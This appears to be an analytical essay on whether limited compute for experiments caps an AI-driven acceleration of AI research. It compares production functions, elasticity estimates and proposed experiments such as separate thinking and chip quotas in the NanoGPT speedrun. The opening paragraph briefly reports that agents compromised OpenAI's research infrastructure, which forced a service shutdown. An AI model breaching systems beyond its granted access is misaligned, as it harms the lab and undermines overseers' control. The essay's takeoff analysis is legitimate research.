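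Something like this happened at OpenAI by accident. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while the staff stayed in place. In principle, comparing the staff's progress before and after would show something about how much compute contributes. But the staff spent part of that time rebuilding their workflows, and OpenAI published figures on computing, not on progress. When it restricted its Astra models further on August 7, researchers moved to other models, and within a week this made up for about 85% of the lost Astra computing. An experimenter would therefore have to set firm limits on total compute.

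A small public problem would be easier to control. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The best runs take less than two minutes, so checking a result takes fairly little compute, although timings are noisy and each check needs many runs. Progress has been regular, and at least one method developed there, the Muon optimizer, has since spread widely.

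METR has tested AI agents on this problem. It estimated from interviews with two contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 of labor, for each 1% improvement. It then ran six agents, starting from a record set in March 2026, and looked for the budget at which further improvements became cheaper to get from people. This budget was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model.

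We can't calculate an elasticity from these results, because METR combined agent labor and compute in a single dollar total and gave the agents continuous access to the same four groups of H100 chips. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks the agents used compute wastefully, so its apparently high share of spending doesn't show how much another chip would have helped them.

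To test for a ceiling, METR or someone else could give each group of agents separate quotas of thinking and of chip time. One design would set each quota at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times a small baseline for that input and run all 16 combinations several times. Every group would start from the same code and have the same number of days. The experimenters would then look for combinations that produced the same improvement, say 5%. Groups that achieve the same improvement must have put in the same research effort, so this comparison works even though later improvements are harder to find than earlier ones.

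If there is a ceiling, even 1,000 times the thinking would not produce the 5% improvement below some amount of chip time, whereas without one, enough additional thinking could always make up for less chip time. Because the timings are noisy, a group also needs a minimum number of runs to confirm any improvement, however clever its ideas, and that minimum could be mistaken for a ceiling. The experimenters would therefore have to do the final checks on separate chips, outside the quota.

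Agents may also stop improving for reasons unrelated to compute. METR suggests a model in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvements, so they do well on small budgets and fall behind people on large ones. The experimenters could distinguish this from a compute ceiling by giving stalled agents more chip time. If the agents start making progress again, compute was limiting them. If they stay stalled, but skilled people can make progress with the original quota, the limit was the agents' ability.

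Testers would need to vary the number of agents and the length of their thinking separately, because parallel agents duplicate each other's work. They would also need agents that hadn't trained on this problem or seen later records. METR couldn't be sure of this for the models it tested, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose whether they train on NanoGPT.

Even a clear result would apply only to a very small model. It would help to decide between values of ρ for raw compute, but it wouldn't show whether research needs near-frontier experiments. To find that out, the experimenters could repeat the test with models 10 and 100 times larger and check how many of the improvements that agents found on the smallest model still worked. If most did, laboratories could replace large experiments with small ones. If the share fell steadily with size, extra labor would speed up frontier research less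 than the speedrun suggested.

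## Does a cap on research effort cap progress itself?

All the ceilings so far limit research effort or the pace of progress. A laboratory working at a limited pace can still improve its algorithms enormously if it has enough time, so the next step is to connect effort with results. Whitfill and Wu do this with an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, set to 1 today. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. F is research effort, the quantity Y in the CES formula, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, for example, quadrupling research effort only doubles dA/dt.

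The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. The growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A, or θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces a lower growth rate as A rises, which is what people mean by ideas getting harder to find. At φ = 0, each doubling of A halves the growth rate for a given level of effort. At φ = 1, constant effort produces steady exponential growth.

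### Two ways to count duplicated work

In this equation, the penalty for duplicated work applies to total effort. If unlimited labor raises effort to s^(1/ρ) times today's level, the growth rate at first rises only by a factor of s^(λ/ρ). At λ = 0.5, Davidson's 32-fold ceiling on effort therefore becomes a 5.7-fold ceiling on the initial growth rate. Halving λ lowers this ceiling as much as doubling |ρ| does, so a moderate penalty matters as much as a large change in the elasticity.

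The penalty also matters when inferring ρ from a believable ceiling. Davidson thinks progress could become at least ten times as fast. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold speedup requires a hundredfold increase in research effort, which corresponds to ρ = −0.15 with equal shares. Treating the tenfold figure as a cap on effort would instead give ρ = −0.30.

The AI Futures Model instead applies its penalties inside the CES function, to each input separately, which leaves the ceiling at 32 with Davidson's values. But if labor counts only as its square root, reaching half the ceiling takes about 190 million times today's labor, which is the square of the roughly 14,000 times needed without the penalty. The penalty on compute means that doubling the chips raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.57 instead of 2.

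The penalty seems to fit better inside the function if researchers duplicate only each other's thinking, and on total effort if their experiments overlap too.

### How far progress goes before it slows down

Suppose unlimited labor arrives all at once and raises research effort to a fixed ceiling C. A then keeps rising, without any maximum. At φ = 0 it rises by the same amount each year, and at φ = 0.5 it eventually rises with the square of time. The growth rate, however, starts at C^λ times today's value and then falls. It is back at today's value when C^λ × A^(φ−1) = 1, which means

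A = C^(λ/(1−φ))

The exponent λ/(1−φ) is called r, the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times algorithms double in quality each time the total research behind them doubles.

This formula may explain Epoch AI's claim that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software-driven acceleration within an order of magnitude. At φ = 0 and λ = 1, r is 1. With equal shares and ρ rounded to −0.4, C is 5.7, so the growth rate returns to its starting value once software is 5.7 times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett gave no derivation, so this is only a reconstruction, but an r of about 1 fits their statement that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if researchers were the only input.

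Other estimates of r are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The table shows how much better algorithms would be when the growth rate returned to today's value.

| Ceiling on research effort | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 5.7 times | 8 times | 27 times |
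| 32 | 32 times | 64 times | 720 times |
| 1,024 | 1,024 times | 4,100 times | 520,000 times |

With a ceiling of 5.7, the claim of less than an order of magnitude holds if r is below 1.33. With Davidson's ceiling of 32, it fails for all three values of r.

A higher ceiling makes the acceleration larger but hardly makes it longer. If g is today's growth rate, the time until growth is back at that rate is

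(1 − C^(−λ)) / ((1−φ) × g)

This can't exceed 1/((1−φ)g), however high the ceiling. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year today, which makes g about 1.1. At φ = 0 and λ = 1, the acceleration lasts 9 months with a ceiling of 5.7 and less than 11 months with any ceiling. In the first case, software would be 17 times as efficient after 2.6 years, no better than if today's growth rate had simply continued. (Today's growth rate, of course, depends on companies adding staff and chips every year.)

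The equation also assumes that improvements reach the AI researchers immediately. Chan and colleagues point out that training runs can take three months or more, so only about three would fit in nine months. A company might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained.

In the Forethought note, Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware, and he gives this a 10–40% chance. With a fixed ceiling on research effort, λ = 1 and the same starting growth rate, a rise that fast would require a ceiling of about 740 if r is 1.9, or 16,000 if r is 1.2. With equal shares, ρ would have to be above −0.11 or −0.07, respectively. An explosion of that size therefore can't happen at ρ = −0.2 unless the ceiling rises.

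### When growth becomes explosive

So far, we have assumed that labor is unlimited from the start. In Whitfill and Wu's model, labor instead grows with A, and they ask when this feedback makes growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

The answer depends on the total power of A on the right-hand side of the equation. If dA/dt is proportional to A^1.5, each doubling of A takes only 71% as long as the one before, and A would reach infinity in a finite time if nothing else intervened. If the power is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The dividing line is a power of 1. With research compute fixed, Whitfill and Wu find three cases:

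| Elasticity | What happens to research effort as A rises | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | It approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | It rises with A^(1−α) | φ + (1−α)λ > 1 |
| σ > 1 | It eventually rises in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing, so growth can be explosive only if ideas get easier to find. But then a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They think an explosion is at least possible if σ is above 1, and the condition for one is then the same as r > 1.

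The middle row shows that removing the ceiling isn't enough for explosive growth. Under Cobb-Douglas, (1−α) × r must also be above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share (α) at about two thirds, which cuts effective returns to a third of r and puts all of their estimates below 1. Even with an r of 1.9, compute's share would have to be below 0.47. With an r of 1.2, it would have to be below 0.17, which is lower than almost any estimate.

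Their estimates of r are uncertain. They measure research effort in the three fields by the number of published papers, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and the plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) nevertheless take the evidence to suggest that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

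These conditions also assume that AI systems can do all of a researcher's work. Until they can, the tasks left to people set a separate limit on research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes how automation raises this limit. More efficient AI brings research effort closer to the limit, but AI has to become more capable to raise it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labor could multiply research effort by about 370 when people still do 10% of the tasks, and by about 130,000 when they do 1%.

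An explosion needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. In Karthik Tadepalli's model, this happens in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is usually the weaker of the two. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Neither result settles the question about chips, because Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments and Davidson and colleagues let higher output pay for more research.

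### Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms provide more experiments, as well as more AI researchers, from the same chips. In the online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's article, he proposed that A should therefore multiply both inputs:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(A × K, A × L)^λ

Here L is the number of AI researchers that the chips could run with today's algorithms. Multiplying both inputs of a CES function by A multiplies its output by A, so F(AK, AL) = A × F(K, L). The right-hand side is therefore proportional to A^(φ+λ), and growth is explosive if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the elasticity. Research effort still has a ceiling at any moment, but the ceiling rises in proportion to A.

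The elasticity then determines the size of the initial jump, while r determines what happens afterwards. Suppose again that labor is unlimited, C is 5.7, φ is 0 and λ is 1. Algorithms now triple in efficiency each year. With a fixed ceiling, they would become about 7 times as efficient in the first year. If the ceiling starts at the same level but rises with A, and ρ is unchanged, the growth rate stays at 5.7 times today's and they would become about 500 times as efficient in that year.

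If r is above 1, growth accelerates. Chan and colleagues calculate that with an r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation.

The reply weakens the case for a ceiling, but it also lowers some estimates of r. If better algorithms will reduce the compute each experiment needs, they presumably did so in the past too. In that case, past progress relied on more experiments than the growth in chips alone would account for.

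Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 show how much this matters. As continuous growth rates, research compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1. With a compute share of 0.67, r is the growth in efficiency divided by the weighted growth in inputs:

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If only hardware counts as compute, Cobb-Douglas reduces the effective returns to a third of 0.96, or 0.32. If better algorithms also multiply compute, that reduction disappears, but effective compute then grew by 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 a year, so r falls to 0.58. Davidson's reply therefore raises the returns from 0.32 to 0.58, not to 0.96. For r to reach 1 with the same growth in inputs, algorithms would have had to become about 33 times as efficient each year, or about 9 times if compute's share were 0.5.

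These numbers are rough. They leave out research outside OpenAI, where inputs probably grew more slowly, and including it would raise r. Epoch AI also argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress. Still, anyone who rejects the ceiling because experiments can use less compute should estimate r on the same assumption.

### Experiments and AI researchers may not improve equally

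Whitfill and Wu accepted the point about experiments needing less compute, but questioned whether one number should describe the efficiency gains for both experiments and AI researchers. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers mostly use inference. A technique that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model may not reduce the compute needed to train one.

Davidson suggested separate technologies, A_exp for experiments and A_cog for cognitive labor. Each has its own φ, and the same research effort improves both:

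dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp × F(A_exp × K, A_cog × L)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog × F(A_exp × K, A_cog × L)^λ

Whitfill then found that if σ is below 1, the slower-growing technology becomes the bottleneck. Cognitive labor then grows explosively only if φ + λ is above 1 for both technologies, or if φ_cog alone is above 1, which is again the case where human researchers would be enough. If σ is above 1, having φ + λ above 1 for one of the two technologies is enough.

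Suppose λ = 0.6, φ_cog = 0.6 and φ_exp = 0.3. Then λ + φ is 1.2 for cognitive labor and 0.9 for experiments, and there is an explosion if the inputs are substitutes but not if they are complements. Whitfill concluded that whether the inputs are complements or substitutes matters only when one technology would explode and the other wouldn't, and said that this had changed his view.

Growth in this example does not explode, but it slows only gradually. Once experiments are the bottleneck, the growth rate of A_exp falls as A_exp^(−0.1), so it halves only after experiments have become about 1,000 times as efficient. A model that does not meet the test for explosive growth can therefore still allow a lot of rapid progress.

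### If experiments have to keep up with the frontier

A skeptic would answer that reducing the compute each experiment needs helps only if researchers can keep running the same experiments. If they need near-frontier experiments, A cancels out of Whitfill and Wu's ratio of research compute to training compute. With fixed chips and no gain in how well researchers extrapolate from smaller runs, neither the number of useful experiments nor the ceiling changes, and growth slows as in the table of ceilings and values of r.

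Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, treat this as an open question. They write that the limited data suggest an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether experiments do need this. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that further research might improve these methods.

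The two views differ in the value of z, where each 1% improvement in algorithms raises the number of useful experiments by z%. Davidson's reply corresponds to z = 1, and the strict near-frontier view to z = 0. When σ is below 1 and labor is abundant, research effort eventually rises with A^z, so growth is explosive if φ + zλ is above 1, which means z must be above 1/r. That threshold is 0.83 if r is 1.2 and 0.53 if r is 1.9. If r is below 1, growth isn't explosive even at z = 1.

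The next table shows how much z matters when the ceiling starts at 5.7 and r is 1.

| z | Efficiency of algorithms when growth is back at today's rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 times today's |
| 0.5 | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 5,800 times |
| 1 | growth never slows down |

Nobody has measured z. Its value depends on whether important improvements carry over from small models to larger ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson calls this a key crux. The scale-dependent changes that Epoch AI describes would keep z low.

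A laboratory may have some control over z. In the same discussion, Whitfill suggested that a company could freeze the frontier by keeping the capability of its largest models constant for a while and training them with less and less compute. With research compute unchanged, it could then run more near-frontier experiments. Davidson agreed that this could work for a time. The company could later use its much larger AI workforce to develop superintelligence, or apply the efficient algorithms to far larger training runs. The second option, like Greenblatt's suggestion that AutomatedCorp aim for smaller models, helps only if most of the methods still work at larger scale.

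### Research taste can raise the ceiling

The AI Futures Model has another way around the ceiling. Its CES function combines coding labor and compute, and the result is experiment throughput, roughly the amount of experimentation the laboratory gets done. The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

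Taste is outside the CES function, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. If unlimited coding labor raised throughput 20-fold and AI researchers had 3.7 times the taste of today's staff, research effort would rise 74-fold on the same chips. The 3.7 figure is the model's default assumption for the ratio of a 99.9th-percentile researcher's taste to a median researcher's.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better automated coding matters less and less as compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. The fastest explosions in its simulations usually come from improvements in research taste alone. If taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles, research effort rises with A^m even at fixed throughput. Growth is then explosive if m is above 1−φ. With Lifland's parameters, the chance of this is 38%. In other simulations, progress stops accelerating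 until the company gets more compute.

Taste that improves with A has the same mathematical effect as experiments that need less compute as A grows, since both multiply what the laboratory learns from its chips. Davidson's ceiling of 32 covers researchers of any intelligence, so it assumes that taste eventually stops helping. In the AI Futures Model, the ceiling on throughput does not require this assumption, although the model does include a limit on taste.

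Taste may well depend on throughput, because researchers acquire much of it by seeing which experiments work, and some of what they learn goes out of date as models change. If it does, a laboratory that can run few experiments will also improve its taste slowly. The model's assumption of exponential gains is also hard to check far above the human range. Extending it to a researcher nine standard deviations above the median gives about 50 times the median researcher's taste, and nobody knows whether experiments 50 times as informative exist.

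Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research judgment gives two rough estimates of m, one from the three-month doubling time for the models' advantage in computing time and one from the 15-month doubling time for their final scores. If algorithmic efficiency and training compute both triple each year, effective compute doubles about 3.2 times a year, so the estimates of m are about 1.3 and 0.25, respectively. With λ = 1 and r between 1.2 and 1.9, the threshold value of m for an explosion is between 0.53 and 0.83. The first estimate is well above that range and the second is well below it, and both are based on one year of results on eight problems.

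## Is the ceiling a fact about research or a product of the formula?

Whether the ceiling applies to research taste depends on where a model's developers put taste in their formula. The ceiling itself also comes from extending a formula far beyond the data, to infinite labor.

In his Forethought note, Davidson objects that many of the economic estimates of ρ come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an AI laboratory's cognitive labor could grow by several orders of magnitude. He adds that nobody designed or tested the CES function for such a range. As far as he knows, economists use it because it is mathematically convenient, and the data don't particularly support its exact form.

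### The same data can fit different limits

Suppose the true function, with compute fixed at 1, is

Y = L^0.3 × [2L/(1+L)]^0.4

As labor grows, the bracket levels off at 2, but L^0.3 keeps growing, so there is no ceiling. *Some properties of a production function* (Chilarescu, 2026) examines the family this function belongs to. The function's elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1 at every ratio of labor to compute, so the inputs are always complements. At today's inputs, labor and compute have equal shares and σ = 0.71, the same as in a CES function with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4.

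| Cognitive labor (today = 1) | CES with ρ = −0.4 | The other function |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 83 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | no ceiling |

The two functions differ by less than 0.003% over a twofold range of labor, from 0.71 to 1.41 times today's level, so no realistic study could tell them apart. They diverge at higher levels of labor because σ is constant in the CES function, while in the other function it rises to 0.87 with ten times today's labor and 0.98 with 100 times. An estimate of σ below 1 therefore implies a ceiling only if σ stays well below 1 as labor becomes abundant.

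Data on AI companies cover a much wider range. If compute has grown 10,000 times as much as labor since 2012, as in the earlier discussion of Greenblatt's argument from history, a laboratory with today's chips and 10,000 times today's labor would have the 2012 ratio of labor to compute. But researchers in 2012 worked on different problems with different methods, and nobody has experience with higher ratios.

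### The Inada conditions

Economic theory offers a general argument against ceilings. Textbook growth models usually assume the Inada conditions, which the economist Ken-ichi Inada set out in 1963. For research, they would be:

- As compute shrinks toward zero, its marginal product rises without limit. As compute grows without bound, its marginal product falls to zero.
- The same is true of labor.

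A CES function with σ below 1 violates the first half of each condition. As compute shrinks toward zero, its marginal product rises only to α^(1/ρ). In Davidson's example this is 32, the same as the ceiling. *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function* (Irmen and Maussner, 2017) works through all the CES cases and finds that only Cobb-Douglas meets every condition.

*Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas* (Barelli and Pessôa, 2003) extends the point beyond CES functions. It shows that any smooth function with diminishing returns lies between two CES functions on each interval. If σ stayed below 0.9 at all high ratios of labor to compute, for example, research effort would stay below a CES function with σ = 0.9, which has a ceiling. If σ stayed above 1.1, the marginal product of labor would never fall to zero. The Inada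 conditions rule out both cases, so if σ settles at a value, it must be 1.

An elasticity that approaches 1 does not make a function Cobb-Douglas, however, as Litina and Palivos (2008), in *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas?*, pointed out in a correction. The following function illustrates the difference:

Y = K × ln(1 + √(L/K)) / ln 2

This production function meets all the Inada conditions and has no ceiling, but once labor is abundant, another hundredfold increase adds only about 3.3 to research effort at today's compute. A million times today's labor gives a speedup of 10, compared with about 150 under Cobb-Douglas with the same initial shares.

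*Do Inada Conditions imply Cobb-Douglas Asymptotic Behavior* (de la Fonteijne, 2015) defends the original conclusion with a new proof. The proof assumes that an input's share cannot fall to zero in the limit, but labor's share does fall to zero in this function. *On the relation between regular variation and the asymptotic elasticity of substitution* (Alcalá, 2014) describes a class of functions for which the conclusion does hold. The converse also fails, because research effort can still have a ceiling if σ approaches 1 slowly enough.

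Irmen and Maussner prove that, given constant returns to scale and diminishing marginal products, the Inada conditions hold exactly when production requires both inputs and an unlimited amount of either input gives unlimited output. For labor, the second of these assumptions is that there is no ceiling, so anyone who cites the Inada conditions against a ceiling on AI research is assuming the answer.

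The conditions also have little independent support. Irmen and Maussner report that economists justify them mainly by analytical convenience, and that Inada gave no economic reason for them. Economists usually impose them to guarantee that a model economy has a single stable equilibrium, which is no reason to expect them to hold in a research lab. De la Fonteijne thinks they are too restrictive to be of much practical use, since they exclude nearly every CES function.

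### Many techniques, each with its own limit

Charles Jones gave a more informative argument for Cobb-Douglas in a 2005 paper that developed his earlier hypothesis about the long run. He treated a production function as a summary of many techniques. Each technique uses inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so adding labor alone hardly raises output. But a firm whose mix of inputs changes can switch to a different technique.

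Suppose a technique produces b units of research per unit of compute and a units per unit of labor, so its output is min(bK, aL). Suppose also that the best available techniques all satisfy a × b = 1. Today, with K = L = 1, the laboratory uses the technique with a = b = 1. If labor rises 100-fold, this technique still produces 1 unit. The laboratory does better with b = 10 and a = 0.1, because its compute and its labor can then each support 10 units. In general, with K still at 1, the best choice is b = √L, which makes output √L too. Output therefore follows a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal shares, even though each technique is Leontief.

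The condition a × b = 1 comes from Jones's assumption that each new technique's compute productivity and labor productivity are independent draws from Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls by a constant factor whenever the value doubles. If that factor is the same for both inputs, a technique that gets twice as much from compute and half as much from labor is just as easy to find as the original.

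For an AI laboratory, the techniques might range from a few large training runs with little analysis to thousands of tiny runs with extensive analysis. Under Cobb-Douglas, this list continues indefinitely, with techniques that get ever more research from each chip. If the list is finite, the speedup has a ceiling, which depends on the technique that gets the most research from each chip. If the best possible technique gets 30 times as much as today's, unlimited labor can speed up research at most 30-fold. Abundant labor might be used to discover better techniques, but only if they exist.

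The result is also fragile. Growiec, in *A new class of production functions*, shows that even slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn it. He lets the two productivities depend on each other. With Leontief techniques and equally shaped distributions for both inputs, the outcome is a CES function with

σ = 1/(1 + pd), or ρ = −pd

Here p measures how quickly very productive ideas become rare, and d measures the dependence between the two productivities. If d is positive, ideas that make good use of compute also tend to make good use of labor. In that case σ is below 1 and the ceiling returns. If d is negative, labor and compute are substitutes.

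Even slight dependence can produce a ceiling. Growiec's illustrations use p = 5, where d = 0.04 is enough to make ρ equal −0.2, with a ceiling of 32 for equal shares. At d = 0.04, if two ideas are chosen at random, the one that makes better use of compute also makes better use of labor 51% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no dependence. Some positive dependence seems likely in AI research. For example, a tool that catches bugs early saves both engineers' time and chip time. A ceiling also appears without any dependence if very productive ideas become rare faster than in a Pareto distribution, as they do in a Weibull distribution.

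In Jones's model, a laboratory could avoid a ceiling even if each of its methods has one. But Growiec notes that no empirical evidence exists on the pattern of dependence, so the model is no strong reason to expect this outcome.

### Routes that need little compute

Davidson similarly argues that a company would choose the route that compute limits least, but he doesn't assume a distribution. He calls the CES function a "weakest link" model, because one scarce input can hold everything back, and suggests that a "strongest link" model may fit AI better, since developers need only one route to work. Forethought suggests another route, a "data flywheel", in which a company's AI systems help generate data for improving them.

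Chambers and Toda (2023) work out the mathematics of this case in *Linearity, Geometry, and Substitution in Aggregate Production*, with land as the scarce input. They assume constant returns to scale and an economy that efficiently divides its other inputs between an activity that uses land and one that doesn't. Above a certain ratio of other inputs to land, total output rises linearly with those other inputs, and the economy-wide elasticity of substitution is infinite, even if land is hard to replace in the activity that uses it.

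With compute in place of land, suppose the main research method is CES with equal shares and ρ = −0.4. A second method uses no compute, but today's entire workforce would produce only 1% of today's research with it. No sensible laboratory would use the second method now, because the same labor adds far more to the main one. The data would therefore contain no sign of the second method and would perfectly fit a ceiling of 5.7 times today's output.

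Once labor reached 59 times today's amount, its marginal product in the main method would fall to 0.01, and all further labor would go to the second method. Research effort would be 13 with 1,000 times today's labor and 103 with 10,000 times. With the main method alone, it would be 4.9 and 5.3.

If every method needs some compute, the one with the highest ceiling sets the limit, even if it is unproductive today. Suppose the second method is a tenth as productive as the main one today but has ρ = −0.1. Its ceiling is 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102, so the whole laboratory's ceiling rises from 5.7 to about 102. But the second method would overtake the main one only at about 50,000 times today's labor.

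These calculations assume that results from different routes add up, as Chambers and Toda's units of output do. In AI research, one route may depend on another. Better software around an existing model, for example, helps only as far as the model can use it. If progress needs all the routes together, the one with the lowest ceiling matters most. A single route may also run out of good ideas sooner than research as a whole. Davidson's argument is strong if at least one route needs little compute and can go far without the others. He gives candidates but no evidence that any of them meets both requirements.

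### Doing the arithmetic by hand

One route needs no experimental chips, because enough researchers could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson, who thinks the idea came from Greenblatt, calls it a "very toy example". He concludes that the assumption of a negative ρ fails in the absolute limit.

Greenblatt's comparison with an abacus implies that replacing one modern chip takes about 10^16 people. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips would need 10^21 people to match its chips, or 10^18 times its current workforce. At ρ = −0.4, adding them would raise the limit on research from 5.7 times today's level to 11.3 times.

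The idea is even stranger with AI researchers, because they run on chips, and a company would get vastly more computing by using those chips directly for the experiments. The argument therefore disproves a strict ceiling as labor goes to infinity, but no real laboratory could use this route to get past the plateau that remains, so the practical question is how high that plateau is.

### Limits of a different shape

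Abandoning the CES function doesn't necessarily mean abandoning the limit. In the comments on the Forethought note, Greenblatt described the asymmetric model mentioned earlier, which caps only the gain from labor. He wrote no formula, but a simple version is

Y = g(K) × m(L)

where g keeps rising with compute and m rises from 1 today to a maximum of, say, 10.

The two models differ on whether extra labor speeds up research more when a laboratory has more chips. In a CES function with equal shares and ρ = −0.4, ten times the labor speeds up research by a factor of 2.4 at today's compute and 4.1 at ten times today's compute, because the extra researchers have more chips to work with. In the asymmetric model, the factor is the same at both levels of compute.

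This is also the model's weak point. A commenter in the same discussion imagined a computer that could finish any practical experiment in under a nanosecond. Researchers could make full use of it only if they interpreted each result and set up the next experiment just as quickly. Faster computers would then make faster thinking more valuable, contrary to the asymmetric model.

For the limit on consecutive experiments that he considered, Davidson suggested another form:

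progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

Here E is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. He offered the formula only as a rough illustration, and it gives positive progress even with no researchers and no experiments. Subtracting log 1000 fixes this and gives log(1 + √(LE)/1000). Progress then rises almost in proportion to √(LE) while √(LE) is far below 1,000, and only logarithmically once it is far above.

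Strictly speaking, this function has no ceiling. If √(LE) is 1,000 today and the number of experiments stays fixed, 100 times the labor gives a speedup of 3.5 and a million times the labor gives 10, the same as the logarithmic function in the discussion of the Inada conditions. These results depend heavily on today's value of √(LE). If it is 100, a million times the labor gives a speedup of 48, and if it is 10,000, only 3.8.

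The table compares the functions, with today's research effort or pace of progress set to 1. Davidson's form uses √(LE) = 1,000 today, and "compute" in its row means the number of experiments.

| Function | Unlimited labor, today's compute | Unlimited compute, today's labor | 100 times as much of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES with ρ = −0.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 100 |
| The same CES function plus the compute-free method | no ceiling | 5.7 | 100 |
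| Cobb-Douglas | no ceiling | no ceiling | 100 |
| Greenblatt's model with a cap of 10 | 10 | no ceiling | at most 10 times the gain from compute alone |
| Davidson's logarithmic form | no ceiling, but 10 at a million times today's labor | no ceiling, but 10 at a million times today's compute | 6.7 |

In the first three rows, a company can always make research faster by expanding its staff and chips together. In Davidson's form this soon stops working well, because the obstacle is the time a sequence of experiments takes. Companies have been expanding both for years, but a similar slowdown in their measured progress could also come from ideas getting harder to find.

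The proposed experiment with separate quotas of thinking and chip time could distinguish some of these functions. Under a CES function with a negative ρ, any given improvement requires minimum amounts of both chip time and thinking. Greenblatt's model has a minimum only for chip time, since enough compute can make up for any shortage of thought. Cobb-Douglas and Davidson's form have neither minimum. When the two inputs have equal shares, both functions depend only on the product of the inputs, so comparing groups that reach the same improvement can't distinguish them. The experimenters would have to measure how much faster the groups improve when both quotas rise together.
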